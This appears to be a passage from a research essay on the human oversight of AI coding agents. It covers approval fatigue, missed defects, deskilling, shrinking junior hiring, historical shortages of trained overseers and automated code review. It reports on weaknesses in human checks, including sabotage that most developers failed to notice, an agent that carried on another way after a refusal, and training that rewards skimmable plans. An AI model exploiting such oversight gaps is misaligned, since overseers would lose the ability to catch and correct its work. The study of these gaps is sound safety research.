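The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that as machines take over more of the work, their operators lose practice and lose track of what the machine is doing, yet still have to step in when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to AI agents. Attention can fade within a session and skill perhaps within months, but a shortage of recruits would take years to reduce the number of experienced overseers.

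### Approving by reflex

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Such requests can lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't simply accept whatever they are shown.

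Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

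If fatigue explains the whole difference, a reviewer is less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command after 50 requests as at the start. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve all along. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work.

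Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of those that people refused. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the human approvals added almost nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

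In an exploratory analysis, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants refused 33% to 60% of the overreaching actions that agents asked to take, depending on the permission system, compared with 14% in Anthropic's experiment. The refusal rate was lowest among participants who had first written their own permission policy. This doesn't prove that writing a policy makes people careless, because the policy also determined which requests they saw. The results of the two experiments differ too much for either to serve as a general detection rate.

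Many users stop reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents' mishaps with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, because asking can mean hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show the script's code, so even an alert reviewer could not have judged it.

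A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One developer in the paper refused several requests, saw the agent carry on another way, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

### Defects in work that looks finished

People who review a finished result have more time than people who approve commands, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

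Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. The tendency long predates AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% when they had the information they needed to catch the system's mistake.

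In two other tasks, the agent's code failed its checks, and a comment explained why. This seems to have made participants more alert, but perhaps only until the agent next wrote correct code. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few to establish the size of the effect, and it may not be real.

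Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. If larger studies confirm these results, firms could not make up for a loss of programming skill by giving their reviewers more practice with agents.

### Several agents at once

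The staffing model assumed that one person can oversee ten agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Most worked with two to four at a time, and three was the most common number.

Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With these tools, the developers used 3.25 agents at peak instead of 2.31 and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. They did not have to review any code, so the experiment measured how many agents they could keep busy, which is presumably more than they could properly check.

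Nobody could read everything that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite figures showing that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. They also cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. An automated monitor that catches every problem therefore achieves little if people dismiss its warnings.

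People check less when they work on several things at once. *The supervision paradox* quotes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people become complacent about an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not fix it.

Overseeing agents may also be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, report a survey of 1,488 US workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, and the risk was highest for those who used several tools or oversaw several agents. The fatigue was self-reported, and the busiest workers may simply be the ones who run the most agents. To set a sensible limit on agents per person, a firm would need an experiment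 that varied that number and counted the errors each person missed, which none of these studies included.

### Working without AI afterwards

Skill loss is harder to measure than inattention because researchers have to test people without AI after a period of using it. In the newest such experiment, from October 2026, 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), those with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. In a later round without help, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the other group rated theirs. Overseers who overestimated themselves in the same way would see no reason to ask for training.

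*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But the participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more often.

Trials that randomly assign access to AI avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such trials by Liu and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, Barcaui, and Fan and colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes another, which Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic with programmers who had to use an unfamiliar code library.

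| Trial | Participants | Later result of the group with AI, compared with the group without |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 | 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the library |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1,222, in several trials | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain still there after a week |
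| Barcaui (2025) | 120 | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |

A difference of 0.42 standard deviations means that the average person who had used AI did worse than about two thirds of those who had not. The results probably vary because people use AI in different ways. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who gained most had asked for explanations. The researchers did not assign these habits, so more motivated learners may have chosen the better ones. But habits can change, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received feedback on their reliance on AI later performed about as well without AI as people who had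 never had it.

Shen and Tamkin's trial is the most relevant to checking agents' work. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the programmers with AI were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all skills needed to review agent-written code. They learned less but finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Most of these trials studied people who were learning something new. Their lower scores mean they gained less skill, which reduces the inflow to the stock. These results do not show that experts lose skill they already have.

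### The Polish endoscopists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence on that question. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

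Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to it. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have reduced them too. A randomised trial had also found that the same class of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it. A comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would have ruled out some of the other explanations.

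### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents give users two jobs at once, getting their own work done and guarding against the agents' mistakes, and that developers design agents mainly for the first. Users face a stream of approval requests and long, dense records of what the agents did. To cope, they take shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

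Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a feedback loop in the training of AI models. A tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour confident, skimmable plans, which make it harder for the next overseer to exercise judgement. A developer who counted the approvals of Anthropic's testers as successes would have rewarded 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

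This loop is still a hypothesis. The paper cites related evidence, such as people preferring and trusting models that flatter them, but no case of an agent that became harder to oversee because of such training. The effect should be weaker where developers train agents mainly on automated tests.

The paper's remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's |
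| Decision design | The agent presents a batch of related changes for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody approves work from which they benefit |

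Most of these remedies come from research on automation and psychology, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents. It acknowledges that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Some of the remedies use up review time. If overseers spend one day a week working without AI, the firm needs 25% more of them to keep the same number of review hours. With its existing staff, the firm will detect more problems only if the practice keeps their detection rate more than 25% higher than it would otherwise be. None of the six groups of remedies includes recruiting and training beginners, so the remedies could preserve the present stock of overseers but not replace those who leave.

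Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs someone to authorise its actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection more support than Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. But developers at work often never learn which defects they missed, and participants who missed defects in the second round were nearly as confident as those who missed them in the first.

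The paper partly agrees that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argues that a tired or unskilled person cannot make good use of an explanation, and that no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule. The dashboard experiment is consistent with this, since developers got more done without feeling more in control.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the more radical objection that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such alignment and that current rules already require oversight. They add that alignment methods often depend on human ratings, and that tired raters may prefer wrong answers. A more modest alternative is to let automated checks handle routine requests and keep people for the few decisions that need them. The paper's remedies include automated checks before human review, and Anthropic's experiment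 supports the idea for permission requests.

### Jobs for beginners

Even a firm that keeps its overseers alert and skilled has to replace those who leave. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises the recent evidence on whether AI is reducing the number of people entering the occupations it affects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had declined substantially in occupations highly exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* reports that an earlier version of their work put the relative decline at 16%. Using US résumés and job advertisements, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not, mainly because adopters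 hired fewer juniors. Rost and Stephany also cite a decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden.

Other researchers doubt that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) note that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. When they account for both, the link between AI and the decline weakens. Firms might be hiring fewer beginners because training them remotely is hard, which would reduce the supply of future overseers just as much but call for a different remedy. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) find no statistically significant link between AI exposure and the employment of people aged 20 to 29 once they account for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause of the decline.

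Fairlie and Wu (2026) find no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. Junior employment could still have fallen in some occupations if graduates found jobs elsewhere. Ando and colleagues (2026) find that online job advertisements for exposed occupations in 110 economies declined after the release of ChatGPT, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones. Gan's survey data, described earlier, did not show a loss of junior jobs either.

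Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for complex ones that call for professional judgement. On a five-point scale, managers who read about complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also rated human oversight as more important, but by only 0.15 points.

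The managers also expected AI to lead them to hire fewer experienced people, as well as fewer beginners, over the next two years. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff, partly to oversee AI. If actual hiring matches the managers' expectations, firms will cut the standardised work on which beginners usually start, without hiring more experienced people to check what AI produces.

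### From fewer beginners to fewer overseers

No employment study has measured a shortage of overseers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* infers one from the fall in junior employment. That inference holds only if the fall lasts, the missing beginners include people who would have become overseers, and firms don't train replacements another way. Beginners take years to become senior, so any resulting shortage could not be visible yet.

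A 16% fall in entry would also have a fairly small effect for a long time. In the profession of 1,000 senior evaluators described earlier, the number of evaluators would stay the same for ten years and then decline slowly towards 840, reaching about 920 roughly 31 years after entry fell. If Anthropic's testers are typical, an overseer loses about 70% of the ability to catch a dangerous command over 50 requests, so for the next few years firms stand to lose far more capacity through inattention than through missing recruits. But an overseer can recover within a day by resting, while a firm that needs more senior reviewers in 2036 has to start training most of them now.

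## Records from other fields where trained overseers ran short

US air traffic control, EU medical device certification and US drug review have all been through long shortages of trained overseers. Their records show how long a shortage can last and what organisations do in the meantime.

### Controllers after the 1981 strike

In August 1981 President Reagan fired over 10,000 striking air traffic controllers. Before the strike, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed about 16,200 controllers. About 13,200 of them were fully qualified, meaning they could work every position in their area. The table combines figures from McLure's *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986) and *Aviation Safety* (1991), both from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

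| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of July 1981 level |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 100% |
| After the strike | 3,400 (McLure) or 5,000 (GAO) | 26% or 38% |
| September 1985 | 8,300 | 63% |
| 1988 | 9,858 | 75% |
| 1990 | 10,824 | 82% |

The FAA first reduced the load by cutting air traffic by about 20%, and it lifted the last of these restrictions in December 1983. It also hired thousands of recruits and obtained a waiver that let them qualify in about half the usual four to five years. Only 58% of those hired after the strike passed the FAA's training academy. At the New York Center, which handles flights between airports, managers estimated that 59% of the academy's graduates dropped out, so fewer than one recruit in four qualified. In four years the centre replaced 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost.

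By September 1990 the FAA counted 17,200 controllers, apparently more than before the strike. But it had started including first-line supervisors, and without them the total was about 15,000. The number of fully qualified controllers was still 18% below its pre-strike level, while airline flights at airports with FAA towers had risen from about 10 million to almost 13 million a year. The FAA was adding about 500 fully qualified controllers a year, a rate that would have restored the 1981 level in about 1995. The Department of Transportation later described the workforce as fully staffed by 1992, which is compatible with the 1995 estimate because the FAA had decided after the strike that it needed fewer controllers.

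Controllers can retire after 25 years, so retirements among those hired in the surge of the early 1980s peaked in 2007. The FAA then had to hire heavily again.

### A slower shortage since 2013

The present shortage built up without any single shock of that size. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by Congress, found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two thirds of the controllers its staffing model called for. A budget freeze, a badly managed change in hiring procedures, a law on the mix of applicants, a 35-day government shutdown and the pandemic each held hiring back. The workforce, including trainees, shrank from 15,211 to 13,448.

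The FAA's published plans gave little sign of a controller shortage. According to the National Academies, the plans typically showed two or three years of extra hiring followed by a steady state, and until 2019 they put current staffing within the target range. They also forecast a need for 12,400 to 13,100 certified controllers in 2024. At the start of that year there were 11,600, including some who were retraining after a transfer.

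When the FAA tried to catch up, it could not train enough people. It needed 3,043 recruits in 2023, according to its model, but the academy could take about 1,800 a year, and the FAA hired 1,512. Almost all of the academy's instructors are former controllers who have reached the mandatory retirement age of 56, and too few retired controllers want to teach. Training on live traffic also takes up current controllers' time.

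Training has also become less productive. The National Academies report that 7% of the people hired in 2010 failed at the academy, compared with 41% of those hired in 2017 and 26% of those hired in 2024. Larger classes tended to have higher failure rates. Of the 2010 recruits, 81% became fully certified, but only 61% of the 2019 recruits had done so by 2024, and another 7% were still in training. At a success rate of 61%, the FAA needs a third more recruits than at 81% to produce the same number of controllers. At the centres that handle flights between airports, the average training time rose from 3.1 to 4.3 years over the same period.

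*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that the FAA hired 2,028 trainees in fiscal year 2025, the most since 2008, and lost 1,460 people at all stages. The agency plans to hire 6,900 more by 2028 but expects the number of certified controllers to grow by only about 620, from 10,694 to 11,312, or one for every 11 recruits. Many recruits will fail, many will replace people who leave, and others will still be in training. The load has grown slowly. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) reports about 10% more flights in 2024 than in 2015, but about 6% fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015.

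### A smaller target

The FAA has also cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, as Lynch (2026) reports in *FAA Cuts Certified Controller Targets in Latest Plan*. Against the 10,694 certified controllers at the end of fiscal year 2025, this reduced the shortfall from about 3,900 to 1,900 without any more controllers qualifying. Most of the cut comes from a new estimate of how much of their time controllers are available to direct traffic, which lowered the factor that allows for training, leave and other duties from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target is proportional to this factor, the change explains about 1,850 of the 2,070 positions cut.

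This could be a correction or a lowered standard. The National Academies' findings give the FAA some support. About 30% of facilities were more than 10% above their staffing targets, and another 30% were more than 10% below. Controllers also spent an average of 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA calculates that better scheduling could raise this to five hours, which would meet the new target with the present staff. But overtime rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, and the FAA warns that this causes fatigue and burnout. NATCA (2025), the controllers' union, put the shortage at about 3,800 and blamed the staffing model.

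The FAA and the union both have an interest in how many controllers are judged to be enough. The National Academies preferred the FAA's traditional model to the alternative that the FAA had developed with the union, but lacked the safety data to test either. So after more than 30 years of staffing models, the number needed is still uncertain. A firm that has just started to count its AI overseers is unlikely to know its own requirement very precisely.

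### Certifying medical devices in the EU

A notified body has to assess most of the riskier kinds of medical device before a company can sell them in the EU. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them companies, that national authorities approve for this work. In 2017 the EU adopted much stricter rules, which affected both the supply of assessments and the demand for them. Every notified body needed a new approval before it could certify anything under these rules, and devices already on the market needed new certificates.

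The first notified body was not approved until January 2019. By late 2022, when the European Commission asked for more time, there were 36. They had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended the planned seven-year transition to as many as 11 years, with deadlines at the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that manufacturers applied by May 2024.

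The number of bodies has grown slowly since then. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025), which helps survey them for the Commission, counted 51 in November 2024, including those that assess only diagnostic tests, and 53 in its latest survey. But the number of bodies is a poor measure of capacity, because each can hire more assessors and learn to work faster under the new rules.

Certificates are a better measure. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports a survey of the members of an association of notified bodies. It gives 5,727, 11,292 and 16,453 certificates for successive years up to 2025, and describes the last step as an increase of only 45%. These must be running totals, since another summary, *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*, puts all the certificates the members had ever issued at 17,260. On that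 reading, they issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025, so their annual output had stopped growing even though the total rose by 45%.

The backlog grew even as the bodies processed more applications. *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027* (Chen, 2026) quotes Commission figures showing that manufacturers had submitted 33,175 applications and received 17,549 certificates by October 2025. Over three years, the share of applications that had led to a certificate rose from 25% to 53%, while the gap between applications and certificates grew from about 6,100 to 15,600. Some of that gap is refused or withdrawn applications, so the true backlog is smaller. The extension probably added to the backlog by giving manufacturers a deadline for applying.

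More assessors would solve only part of the problem. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a product together with its maker's quality system. On average, manufacturers have the application for 58% of that time, for example while they answer questions. If a certificate takes 15 months, doubling the notified body's speed would save about three months. Notified bodies most often refused applications because the applications were incomplete.

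### Drug review before and after industry fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. In the early 1990s it had too few reviewers, and approval often took about two years or more. A 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, made companies pay fees for drug reviews. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would complete 90% of standard reviews within 12 months and 90% of priority reviews within six. The goal for 1994 was 55%, and it rose in steps, which gave the agency time to hire and train people.

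GAO found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the number of reviewers had risen by 77% in eight years, and that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Approval times had been falling before the law too, so the fees don't account for the whole decline. Still, this is the clearest recovery of the three cases. The FDA had a steady source of money tied to its workload, and the law barred Congress from simply replacing the existing budget with fees.

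It is less clear whether faster review made drugs less safe. GAO found that 3.1% of new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With a few hundred drugs in each period, the difference is about one drug. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant difference in their own analysis. If the effect is real, some reviewers finished difficult cases too quickly, which could easily be missed in an average for the whole period.

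The law also favoured one stage of oversight over others. For the first ten years, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. GAO found that activities not funded by fees received a shrinking share of the agency's budget.

### How a lower standard hides a shortage

In all three cases there was a visible queue of delayed flights or pending applications. Many services have no such warning, because their staff can always get through the work by spending less time on it. Oliva and Sterman's *Cutting corners and working overtime*, mentioned earlier, presents a model of a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank, fitted to the centre's records and supplemented by interviews and observation. When requests exceeded capacity, employees worked some overtime but also spent less time on each customer. The shorter time then became the new standard and hardly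 recovered when the pressure eased, so temporary shortages caused a permanent loss of quality.

Managers may not notice, because the number of staff they need depends on the standard:

staff needed = cases × standard time per case / working hours per person

Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week and handle 8,000 cases at 30 minutes each. The number of cases then rises by 10%, to 8,800, so the centre needs 110 people at that pace. If the staff instead cut the time per case to just over 27 minutes, no backlog forms. A manager who updates the standard to the new time will calculate that the centre needs 100 people. If the number of cases later falls back to 8,000, the same calculation gives 91, and the manager may cut nine jobs.

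McLure surveyed air traffic controllers around New York in 1985 and found a similar problem. Controllers give pilots extra traffic advisories when they have time, and a third said they often refused requests for them. About 77% of the radar controllers thought they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 181 of the 473 controllers they supervised, but facility managers, who could have asked for more staff, thought it was true of only four.

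Air traffic controllers can lower their standards only so far, because breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft are measurable. Reviewers of AI agents' work have no equivalent limit. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a code change instead of ten can still approve it, and the errors may not surface for months. The bank is therefore probably a closer analogy than air traffic control, although it is only one service centre and standards may fall at a different speed elsewhere.

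### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman describe a related problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001) and *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002). An organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much they achieve per hour. Capability is a stock that declines unless people spend time on training, maintenance and better methods. Under pressure, they shift that time to production. Output rises at once, while capability declines later and gradually.

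A team of overseers could fall into the trap as follows. Each person works 40 hours a week, spends eight of them on training and better tools, and checks ten cases an hour in the other 32, or 320 a week. When the load rises, the team drops the eight hours of training and tool work, and each person checks 400 cases a week. Without that work, capability declines by 2% a month, so after a year each person checks about 314 cases a week, fewer than before, and after two years about 246.

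Restoring training time is harder than cutting it. If the team goes back to eight hours of training at that point, its output first drops to 197 cases a week, because it has fewer hours for checking and its capability is still low. If capability recovers at the same 2% a month, applied to the remaining shortfall, the team needs just over two years to return to 246. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog will find it hard to accept a fifth less output now for a gain that far away.

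Repenning and Sterman studied this pattern in improvement programmes at a manufacturing company and added a psychological explanation. Managers who see low output tend to blame lazy or undisciplined workers instead of the process. They demand more effort, and output rises, partly because workers secretly skip improvement work. The managers conclude they were right about the workers and push harder next time.

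Air traffic control could fall into such a trap. Trainees who have mastered some positions can work those positions alone, so a busy facility may use them to handle traffic instead of teaching them the rest. The National Academies did not find that training generally took longer at facilities with few certified controllers, but considered this a possible problem at some of the largest facilities. The FAA now monitors each trainee's progress and has removed managers who did not give training enough priority. During the pandemic, it stopped or slowed training at many facilities for up to two years to limit the number of people on site. The decision was understandable, but it reduced the number of people who qualified later.

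### Growth and underinvestment

Both mechanisms can worsen a wider pattern that Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) calls "growth and underinvestment". It goes back to a model Forrester published in 1968. A company grows until its capacity is strained. Deliveries slow down, customers leave, and demand stops growing. Managers then see no reason to build more capacity, although the lack of capacity stopped the growth. If they have also got used to slow deliveries, they may not see them as a problem.

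Falling standards hide the shortage, and the capability trap uses up the time needed to fix it. The FAA's plans before the pandemic partly resemble the falling-standards pattern. The agency's long-term goal settled at 14,000 to 14,500 controllers and trainees, below the roughly 15,000 it employed in 2012, and its shrinking workforce looked adequate against that goal. Flat traffic may have justified some of the reduction. In 2024 the FAA was planning for almost 15,800.

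In Forrester's company, customers notice late deliveries and go elsewhere, which limits the load even if it also misleads the managers. People who rely on an AI agent's work often cannot tell whether anyone checked it, so demand for agents can keep growing while the checking gets worse. The gap can then become much larger than the one in Forrester's company.

### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference from AI is the speed of growth. Flights in the US increased by about 1% a year between 2015 and 2024, and about 9% of controllers leave each year. With three years of training, the staffing model's formula requires about 0.10 successful recruits a year for each controller needed, compared with 3.2 for a firm whose load doubles every year. The FAA missed even this requirement for most of a decade. Growth in medical device applications was closer to that of AI, since they quadrupled in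 three years. But that was a single wave caused by a change in the law, and the EU could respond by postponing the deadline.

All three institutions can also delay the work they oversee. The FAA delays flights when it has too few controllers, and a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, as does a new medical device until it is certified. A shortage of overseers therefore mainly causes delays. The National Academies found that 19 large, understaffed facilities handled 27% of commercial flights but accounted for 40% of all delays. An AI agent usually keeps working unless its owner requires approval, so the same shortage would leave work unchecked. The EU's AI Act does require approval by a notified body for a few kinds of AI system, which could produce queues like those for medical devices.

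Unlike drugs, AI systems can do some of the work of their own oversight, as in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. This could let oversight capacity grow far faster than it did in any of these professions, though blind spots that AI checkers may share with the agents would limit what they catch. Air traffic control has waited decades for automation to relieve its staff. In 1986 McLure told Congress that the first major labour-saving features of a planned automated system would not arrive until at least the early 1990s. In its plan for 2026, the FAA again promises new automation that will reduce controllers' workload, and meanwhile it is paying $259 million a year for overtime.

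## Which interventions close the gap

The firm in the staffing model quadrupled its hiring and could still check only 11% of its agents' work in year 4. The table shows the effect other remedies would have had. Each row changes one part of the model and keeps the rest: the load doubles every year, the firm hires 400 recruits a year, training takes two years and 10% of overseers leave each year.

| Change | Coverage in year 4 | Coverage in year 8 |
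|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1% |
| Training takes one year | 13% | 1% |
| Only 5% of overseers leave each year | 13% | 1% |
| 800 recruits a year | 18% | 2% |
| Firm checks only the riskiest quarter of the work | 45% of that quarter | 4% of that quarter |
| Load doubles every two years | 45% | 16% |
| Output per overseer grows by 50% a year | 57% | 26% |

Doubling the number of recruits delays the decline by less than a year. In year 5, the firm with 800 recruits a year has 10.6% coverage, less than the firm with 400 had in year 4. Checking only the riskiest quarter of the load delays the decline by about two years, because after two doublings that quarter is as large as the whole load was before them. Slower growth in the load gives the same 45% coverage in year 4 as checking the riskiest quarter, but four times as much by year 8.

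One-off gains therefore only delay the decline, and the outcome depends on growth rates. Even the last two remedies only slow the decline if the firm uses just one of them. With both, output per overseer grows by 50% a year and the load by 41%, so coverage stays at 100% throughout with the same 400 recruits. Better tools have a lasting effect only if they keep improving. If a tool doubles each overseer's output just once, coverage in year 4 is 23%, and the advantage is gone a year later.

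### Automated review of code

The best evidence of rapid improvement comes from code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review agents on 1,800 code changes that had each introduced a bug people later found. The agents weren't told that the changes contained bugs, and they succeeded if one of their five most important comments identified the bug. On 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the success rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 five months later. A review by the newer model took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

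The share of bugs the agents missed fell from 52% to 28%. This makes the software safer, but it saves reviewers time only if they stop reading the changes an agent has approved, rather than checking them for the remaining 28%.

Human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs only because the researchers took half of the bugs from reviewers' comments and half from problems found later. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had missed. Since those were half of all the bugs, this adds 32.1 percentage points to the reviewers' 50%, which gives the benchmark's figure of 82.1% for people and agents together. That figure holds only if people would review just as carefully with an agent's comments in front of them.

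*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 practitioners, gives reason to doubt this. According to Yang and colleagues, automatically generated reviews redirected the practitioners' attention. The practitioners found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The tools were older and weaker than today's agents, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a list of comments than of what today's agents would add.

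The agents also did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so finding them took more knowledge of the rest of the program. The benchmark also does not count false alarms, and somebody has to read the roughly six comments the best agent made per change.

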